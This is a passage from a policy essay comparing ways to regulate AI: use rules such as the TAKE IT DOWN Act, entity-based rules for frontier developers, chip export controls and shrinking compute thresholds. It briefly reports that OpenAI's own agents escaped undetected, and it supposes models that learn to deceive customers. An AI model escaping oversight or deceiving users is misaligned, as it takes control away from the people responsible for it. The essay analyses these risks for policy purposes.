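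**Authentication** protects against deception, such as scams that use a cloned voice. If a company confirms every large payment by calling back on a number it already has, even a perfect imitation isn't enough to get the money. This works well between people who already deal with each other, but it does less for a fan who has no established way to check an investment offer that appears to come from a streamer.

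**Incident response** begins after other defences have failed and stops one break-in from spreading. Staff disconnect affected computers, restore data from backups and warn other likely targets. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to run early-warning systems and pass on information quickly. Speed matters a great deal, yet OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents had escaped.

All four defences work against attackers who use no AI, so the money is not wasted if forecasts about AI prove wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have still spent too little on them. A president acting alone can give orders to a few AI companies, but resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies and private bodies. They admit that the US government is not known for doing this well. This is a serious weakness in their position, because a policy that depends on thousands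 of competent organisations may fail where a cruder one aimed at five companies would succeed.

The task of strengthening defences is also growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience" (Woollaston, 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*), but a foundation cannot require hospitals to install software patches.

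### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

An American law on sexual deepfakes shows how a rule on conduct works when regulators cannot control the model. A student could download an open-weight image model, give it a classmate's photograph and produce a realistic fake nude on a home computer. No hosting company would see the request, and the model's developer might be abroad.

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of someone online without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

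| What someone does | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Makes a fake of an adult and keeps it | No offence |
| Publishes a fake of an adult, intending or causing harm | Up to 2 years in prison |
| Publishes a fake of a minor to humiliate the minor or for sexual gratification | Up to 3 years |
| Threatens to publish a fake in order to coerce or distress someone | Up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor |
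| Runs a platform and ignores a valid removal request | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |
| Releases an image model that can make such fakes | No offence |

The student in the example commits no offence under the Act until they post the picture online or threaten to. The Act does not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a court might decide that sending an image to one other person does not count as publishing. A fake must also look authentic to a reasonable person, so the Act may not cover a crude one.

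The Act's removal rule may not cover fakes. It mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal part of the Act treats "digital forgeries" separately, so a platform could argue that it need not remove them. The Congressional Research Service finds support for both readings. It also reports that the highest courts of six states have upheld bans on publishing intimate images similar to the Act's criminal ban. The removal rule is more open to challenge than that ban, because platforms may delete lawful pictures and the Act gives the person who posted them no way to appeal.

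Prosecutors have begun to use the law. They had won three cases by July 2026, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Court Watch. Each offender had targeted several women. Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged two more men in May, one of whom had allegedly published at least 240 albums of AI-generated pornography. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the government seized websites carrying such images in June.

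The first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Ohio, received 15 years in September 2026. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so the length of his sentence is little evidence of how courts punish violations of the Act alone. Ohio has no deepfake law of its own, though IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* reports that almost every state has criminal rules on deepfakes.

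The Federal Trade Commission has enforced the removal rule since May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026) invited complaints about platforms that had not set up a removal process. It also warned 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its letters, the FTC objected to the missing removal process but said the letters were not a formal finding that anyone had broken the law. A site that removed images on request could apparently satisfy the rule and keep making new ones.

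The offenders in these cases were discovered because they published images or contacted their victims. Nobody knows how many fakes stay on private computers, so we can't infer from three successful prosecutions what share of offenders are caught. Court Watch doubts that the Act can prevent isolated abuse by former partners, classmates or colleagues while the models remain available.

A law could go further and punish possession. American law already does this for sexual images of real children. A Utah man was sentenced to five years in prison after police found digitally altered abuse images on his phone, according to the Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). But in August 2026, Cole reports, a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The defendant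 in that case still faces charges for producing and distributing them. A ban on possessing fakes of adults would also be hard to enforce without searching many people's devices.

Minnesota has instead targeted the tool, with a law against "nudification" technology. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in July 2026. Masnick (2026) condemns nudify apps but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. If the law survives, it could make such services harder to find, which would deter casual users, but it would do little to stop someone who already had a model on a home computer.

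The Act does not cover fakes that are kept private. These still violate the person in them, but much of the humiliation and harassment comes from circulation, which the Act does cover, so the gap does limited damage. A similar gap would be more serious for someone who privately uses a model to design a weapon.

### Harm that punishment cannot undo

Rules on how people use AI work only if the authorities can catch the person responsible. Strahler sent messages to women who went to the police, but the members of a ransomware gang may live in a country that won't extradite them. Supporters reply that all crime has this problem, and that some rules don't require catching the offender. For example, a platform can remove an image without knowing who posted it.

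Punishment also comes late. Police charged Strahler with misdemeanours in January 2025 and released him. He went on harassing his victims, and federal authorities did not arrest him until June. Supporters can point out that many rules on use apply before anyone is hurt. The Take It Down Act covers threats, and a regulator can require a bank to have an employee review loan refusals before customers receive them.

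That reply fails for the worst cases. Someone who released a pathogen could never compensate the families of thousands of victims, and prison does not deter a person who expects to die in the attack. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes how many people in AI safety reason from this. AI may make such attacks much easier, some people would certainly try them, and society cannot reliably stop them at present. Since one success could kill thousands or millions, they conclude that only strict control over access to the models will be enough. Toner thinks all of this is basically right except the conclusion.

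Supporters of use regulation must therefore rely mostly on resilience to protect against catastrophe, because criminal law cannot provide that protection. Screening and patching act before the harm, but only if they are in place in time. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on models can delay the spread of the abilities by a few months at most, and conclude that governments should prepare for that spread. Someone who thinks hospitals need years to prepare could accept their estimate but conclude that every month of delay is worth having. The disagreement is partly about how long the adaptation buffer is and partly about whether governments would use it.

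### The burden on deployers

Rules on use can bind every employer, bank and school that buys an AI product, while rules on frontier development bind a few companies. Critics say the EU's rules on "high-risk" systems have this broad reach. The AI Act classifies these systems mainly by purpose, such as sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness or marking exams. A company that sells one has to manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses it must follow the instructions, keep its logs and assign competent staff to supervise it. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it.

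These duties cost a small firm more, relative to its size, than a large one with its own compliance department. The main ones were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. American businesses also complain about having to comply with 50 different sets of state rules.

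Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that supporters of use rules say these rules protect innovation by leaving developers free to experiment. The EU's rules suggest that some of the burden then shifts to developers' customers, who know much less about the model. A clinic, for example, cannot judge whether a diagnostic tool suits its patients if nobody will disclose what data went into it. Use rules therefore work better when developers must document their models, which is itself a rule about development.

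Supporters answer that most uses of AI are not high-risk, and that banks and hospitals already have specialist regulators who can deal with AI in their ordinary work. A legislature could also drop most of the paperwork, hold employers liable for discrimination, and let them decide how to prevent it. This would cost careful firms much less, but rejected applicants would have to discover the discrimination and prove it in court.

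## The case for regulating AI companies and computing hardware

A third group of experts would regulate the companies that build frontier models, or the chips they build them with, rather than AI's use or the models themselves. Rules on use apply to millions of people and organisations, and rules on models have to define something that developers change every few months.

### Why a single model is a poor target

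The AI policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make the main argument for regulating companies in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They propose entity-based regulation, in which a developer's duties depend on what kind of company it is rather than on the properties of one model. Ball has since advised the White House and become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Stout. OpenAI is one of the companies the proposal would regulate.

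Their main example of a badly aimed law is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, and it did better the longer it reasoned. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computing power a model uses after training, which now has a large effect on what the model can do.

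Developers also combine models, using extra software called scaffolding to connect them to tools and to each other. Dozens of small models working in parallel could be more dangerous than one large model, even if each is under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with two models. One is a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that information. Testing either model alone could miss the serious danger, which comes from using them together.

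Even counting training compute is difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the compute a developer used to generate artificial training data or repeat a failed run. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute that runs it might count as training. Two states that count differently could disagree about whether the same model is covered, and developers would have a reason to stay just below the compute threshold. A law could avoid these problems by covering any model that proves dangerous, but this would give developers a reason not to look for danger.

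The Hugging Face breach supports much of this argument. Its causes included weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and managers' failure to notice the warning signs. A regulator that examined one model in isolation might have found neither problem.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think individual uses are an even worse target for regulation meant to address the most serious risks. A customer can't tell whether a model learned during training to deceive people, and may be the person it deceives. Laws on use can also cover far more than legislators intended. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required many companies to write a risk plan and an impact assessment whenever AI could materially affect someone's access to a job. Social media algorithms decide who sees a job advertisement, so an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media.

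### What a company would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so a regulator with few technical experts could concentrate on those firms and leave start-ups alone.

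One argument for regulating AI companies is that they resemble banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. They supervise the whole bank, however, because bad management can make its products risky overnight. A developer that hosts a model is more like a bank, since it can change the model, its tools or its safeguards at any time.

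Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose how strict the duties should be, partly because they may disagree. A light law would require a company to disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous new abilities it found. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most consequential decisions. The strictest would resemble the regulation of nuclear power plants, with operating licences, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

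Company-wide duties also remove the need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust and recombine existing models, so a law that requires a report on each new model would lead to disputes over which changes count. Under an entity-based law, a company could report at fixed intervals on everything it was training, storing or offering, and report sooner if it made a decision likely to increase its models' abilities substantially. The law could also cover more than models, such as how a company protects a valuable training method from spies or screens employees who could sabotage its security.

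As a first step, Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept a mixed approach in which training one very large model brings the whole company under the law. California's SB 53 is similar, since some of its duties cover a company's security and its internal use of models.

### Developers the law would miss

A company might try to escape regulation by dividing its research spending among several subsidiaries. This is the easier problem to solve. Courts and regulators already treat related firms as one for some purposes in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. Few companies can build a frontier model, so an attempt to hide one would be obvious.

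Foreign developers are harder to regulate. American law can put conditions on a Chinese company that sells services in the United States, but it has little power over one that publishes model weights from Beijing and has no American staff, customers or assets. Any rule on foreign development has this limit, whether it applies to companies or models.

The $1 billion trigger also leaves a gap within the United States. A small American firm could download a capable open-weight model, spend $2 million fine-tuning it to break into computers, and sell the result, having spent one five-hundredth of the amount that triggers the law. The original developer might be covered, but it no longer controls the model. Lowering the trigger enough to cover the small firm would also cover thousands of harmless ones. Low compute thresholds have the same problem.

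Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this. They say that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, entity-based rules would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they have no very good answer for the remaining risk. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would endanger personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would instead support massive spending on protecting critical infrastructure, which Kapoor and Narayanan also want. Entity-based regulation is therefore best judged as a way to supervise frontier laboratories, where it covers accidents and internal use better than rules on individual models do.

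Ball has since argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development, a claim that Stout disputes. If Ball is right, an entity-based law would add costs for the companies that already face competition from free models. Those costs would be small if the law required only disclosure, but could be large under nuclear-style supervision.

### Chips as a chokepoint

Regulating hardware could reach some developers that a law on companies cannot, because Chinese laboratories also want American-designed chips. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They pointed out that regulators can count chips, measure their performance and trace who has them, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms easily and secretly.

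The supply chain is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits. A government that influences any of the three can affect the world's supply. Ownership is concentrated too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites 2025 figures that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and about 15% in China.

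Governments could use this position to find out who is training large models, decide who gets computing power, or enforce other rules by cutting off developers that break them. The United States has mostly used it against China, introducing export controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and extending them several times since, though not steadily.

| Measure | How it works | Status in early December 2026 |
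|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | A seller needs a US licence to ship advanced chips to China and certain other countries | In force since 2022, with many changes |
| Limits on overseas rental | A seller needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Customer checks under the export rules | Data centres and chip exporters must find out who owns or controls their customers | In force as part of the rental rule |
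| General identity checks for cloud customers | Cloud companies would verify anyone who rents enough chips for a large training run | Proposed |
| On-chip verification | A chip would prove where it is or what kind of job it is running | Proposed |
| Export controls on closed models' weights | A developer would need a licence to send certain weights abroad | Adopted in January 2025, never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 |

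For years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip in another country over the internet. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, closes this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

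"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to one data centre or to several that work together as a unit. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese developer would struggle to train a frontier model within that limit, though it might rent from several unconnected data centres and use each for a different experiment.

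The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. A manufacturer must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise, and the bureau has reduced the ways to do so when the designer is in a restricted country.

### Chips that report on themselves

Export controls depend on paperwork and inspections, so officials learn little about what happens to a chip after delivery. Supporters of on-chip verification want the hardware to provide that information. In one design, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with the key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away.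 A chip registered in Singapore but moved to Shanghai would fail this test when the server is in Singapore.

In a more ambitious design, the chip would record the size of a training run and sign the record with the same kind of key. An inspector could then confirm, without seeing the model or the data, that the developer had declared the run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also discusses chips that would limit how much computing power an unverified job could use. Such chips could help enforce a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

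Chip makers already sell processors that can prove they are genuine and are running unaltered software. Using these features to enforce export rules or a treaty is much harder, because the chip's owner has physical possession of it and may want to defeat them. Millions of chips already in use were also not designed for this, so a verification scheme would miss them until their owners replaced them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges the problem of older hardware and the risk to civil liberties if every powerful chip reports to an authority.

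### Smuggling, rental and Chinese chips

Most of what Sastry and his colleagues predicted about evasion of chip controls has happened. In a passage that *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes, they expected buyers to smuggle chips, rent them through the cloud or use chips outside the controls, and later to learn to work with larger numbers of weaker chips.

US prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to train a model to the EU's threshold in about two months but far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands that leading developers use. But this was only one network, and by November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions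 of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

Enforcement can also be slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips, in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its export blacklist in November 2026 over suspected diversion of chips to China. Frontier developers can train several generations of models in the 17 months that passed between the inspection and the blacklisting.

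The best-known accusation concerns Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote in a social media post that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s, an advanced Nvidia chip that American rules bar Chinese firms from buying. He said that it had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports the post, which also contained the distillation claim. If he is right about the chips, one of the strongest open-weight models exists partly because the controls failed. But he described the training use only as likely, and a social media post is weaker evidence than a criminal case.

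Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House and argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, though he did not deny that Moonshot had the chips. Nvidia also joined Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations in a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to an article in Lawfare. Nvidia has a financial interest in open models because it sells the chips that people use to run them.

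Four months after the accusation, the Bureau of Industry and Security added Thailand to a list of five countries with a high risk of diversion, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips there, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. Support for stricter limits had grown that month during a scandal in which Huang briefly lost his job. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that members of both parties called for tougher controls, and that Huang and the Commerce Secretary had pushed to relax them.

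Some gaps remain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) describes a letter in which senators asked the Commerce Department to address smuggling, remote access and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. EconoTimes has also reported that US records show approvals to sell China more than 879,000 AI chips. Those chips may not all have been delivered, and the figure doesn't account for how powerful they are. Even so, $3 billion worth of smuggled chips at $30,000 each would be only 100,000 chips, so Washington's licensing decisions may affect China's supply more than smuggling does.

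China could eventually make the controls irrelevant by producing enough advanced chips itself. It has built new immersion lithography tools, which print circuits on silicon by shining light through a thin layer of water. In *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) judges that these tools were not yet ready for production as of October. He warns that American and allied companies are speeding up China's progress by servicing equipment there, and argues that existing US rules could stop this. The chokepoint therefore still works, but its value depends on how long China takes to build a replacement and whether allies cooperate in the meantime.

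Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that laboratories have adapted by making their models more efficient. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has released highly competitive open-weight models despite the controls. These releases are evidence against chip controls being able to keep a rival from the frontier altogether, but weaker evidence that the controls have no effect, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips.

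### Training a model and running it

A chip shortage hinders training a frontier model far more than running an existing one. A model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations for each token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. With such a model, the 760 H100s that would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP could produce about 13 million 1,000-token answers a day, even if they were only a tenth as efficient at this as at training. A criminal who wanted a few hundred answers could manage with one chip, or an ordinary computer if the model were small enough.

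Hardware rules limit very large operations. Models that reason for a long time use many more tokens, and a laboratory needs a great many chips to run thousands of agents that work on its next model. Controls on chip supply could therefore slow automated research in China or restrict a state's hacking campaign. They offer almost no protection against a small group that downloads a dangerous model and uses it privately.

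*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still be useful even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but only if the controls target the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest candidate, because a developer needs them before there are any weights to publish. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models showed that access to a closed model is another, but the company could not check every user's nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

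Published weights offer no such chokepoint. Even the January 2025 rule on exporting weights exempted any that a developer had made public, as a LessWrong essay also called *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. A government could remove that exemption for its own developers, but Just Security warns that the developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access in practice. Export controls would also do little about misuse at home, since an American who downloads and uses a model in the United States isn't exporting it.

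## Whether rules can keep up with falling training costs

Chip controls and compute thresholds rest on the assumption that training a dangerous model takes enormous computing power. Developers need less computing power every year to reach a given level of ability, so a threshold written into law starts to go out of date as soon as legislators choose it. How much this weakens development regulation depends on how fast the compute needed falls and how quickly governments can adjust.

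David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Policy researchers call this the Collingridge dilemma. He advised favouring decisions that are cheap to correct.

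The first half of the dilemma describes 2023, when Amodei thought binding rules were premature. The second half is a worse problem for AI than for most technologies, because no government can take back published model weights, whereas a city can still rebuild its roads at great cost.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI later. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He thinks governments could reverse AI companies' political influence or tampering with chip monitors, but considers better training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He wants governments to act now to preserve the option of restraint, while doing so is fairly easy.

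### Laws and model releases

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses, and the Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The EU published the law in July 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

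An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed most of the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amendment took effect six days before the original deadline, on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gained time.

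Models are replaced much faster than laws like the AI Act take effect. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period, mainly because rivals released newer models. A model's developer typically stopped serving it after 16 months. About four models with that lifespan could have followed one another between the AI Act's proposal and its enforcement.

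OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually quickly, so models probably stay in use longer elsewhere. Legislators don't have to rewrite a law for every new model if its terms are general enough. Some governments also move faster than the EU. California's SB 53, for example, took about a year from introduction to entry into force. Slow lawmaking does the most damage when a law contains a technical number.

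### How a compute threshold loses its meaning

Regulators who set a compute threshold are using training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms and data weaken that link because they get more out of each operation. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same amount of training compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

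Distillation also saves compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities using about 3% of the training compute. A threshold that counts only the student's own training would include that 3% but leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

Reasoning models such as o1 further weaken the link between training compute and capability, because they use more computing power for each answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that switching to such models was equivalent to using about ten times as much compute in the main training run. By that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match a conventional one trained with 10^26. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of reasoning might need large data centres, which regulators could already be monitoring.

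Further training after the main run has a similar effect. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on this later stage, using a smaller model. The EU threshold counts this training, since the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* refers to the cumulative amount of computation. But the same amount of compute can add more ability at this stage than in the main run, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability.

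These changes may already have affected California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post summarising figures published by Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, even counting later training, and many took considerably less. A reply to the post points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more. If so, SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company, but the requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model may not have applied to several of its models.

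### Estimates of the rate

Researchers have two main ways to measure how fast the training compute needed for a given ability falls. They can choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this with as few as three models per line. Researchers can also fit a statistical model to ability, compute and release date together. Both methods suffer from poor data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach top scores on the tests.

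Epoch AI's Anson Ho reviewed published estimates of how fast the compute required for training falls, and found that their margins of error ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic showed that without this assumption the rate could be up to nine times slower.

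*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an ability another developer has already reached falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, one of the highest estimates available. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that this result depends on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure scientific progress. A regulator may still care about the higher figure, because if the first model with a dangerous ability was trained inefficiently, the next one could need far less compute.

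*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress that closely agree, at about threefold or fourfold a year. One of them measures the cost of running models rather than training them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Gundlach and colleagues doubt that training efficiency improves at a single rate. Earlier researchers had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without particular innovations and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale, even after adding estimates from other studies. They attribute most of the remainder to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. One was the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other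 was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

When they extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. They also found that the rate depends on the baseline model. The same series of ever-larger models becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as a standard transformer throughout.

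If this is right, small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than large developers have, and a limit on computing power would also slow the fall in required compute. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the experiments used tiny models and Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, expects compute limits to slow that fall less. He catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models and found that researchers limited to eight H100 chips could still have developed half of them. But that figure counts every innovation equally, and if a few produced most of the gain, the half that small laboratories could develop may matter little.

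The price of using a model is also falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined test scores with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. On a test of graduate-level science, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attribute a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. Zhang and colleagues find that prices adjusted for quality fall by about 70% a year, or roughly 3.3-fold.

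Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose threefold to eighteenfold a year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Running a model with the previous year's abilities still gets cheaper.

### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to train a model with that ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the compute needed is 10^26/g^t FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 once t exceeds ln 10/ln g. That takes about 2.1 years if g is 3, and one year if g is 10.

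The table includes both ends of Ho's range. It assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the original model would have needed 100,000 chips for 29 days.

| Yearly factor g | Time until the ability needs less than 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after three years | Chips needed to train it in 29 days after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 12,500 |
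| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 1 year | 10^23 | 100 |
| 50 | 7 months | 8 × 10^20 | 1 |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does a similar calculation for chips. If the number of chips needed to train a model falls threefold each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Real progress is less regular, especially if most of it comes from a few large innovations.

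A fixed compute threshold stops covering the abilities it was set to cover as models reach them with less compute, and it covers more companies as ordinary training runs grow. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in Gundlach et al. (2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months.

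David Sacks makes this complaint about a draft US bill that he attributes to Anthropic, which also sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He warned in October that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's figures suggest that the gap is tenfold or less for most of its recent models.

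A legislature could instead raise the threshold as the frontier advances. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but the compute required for older abilities would fall below the threshold sooner. If the threshold rose 4.1-fold a year from 10^25 while the compute required for an ability fell threefold a year, the required compute would drop below the threshold after about 11 months instead of 2.1 years. If the required compute fell tenfold a year, this would take about seven months.

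Lowering the threshold by a factor of g each year would keep the ability covered. But if g were 10, the threshold would reach 10^23 within two years, and the law would apply to any university or start-up that could use 100 chips for a month. Barnett expects compute rules to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The choice of threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold that rises with the frontier can help a government learn what the newest models can do and warn defenders. It cannot stop those abilities from spreading, so it protects people only if hospitals, software companies and others act on the warning within a year or so.

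### A first filter

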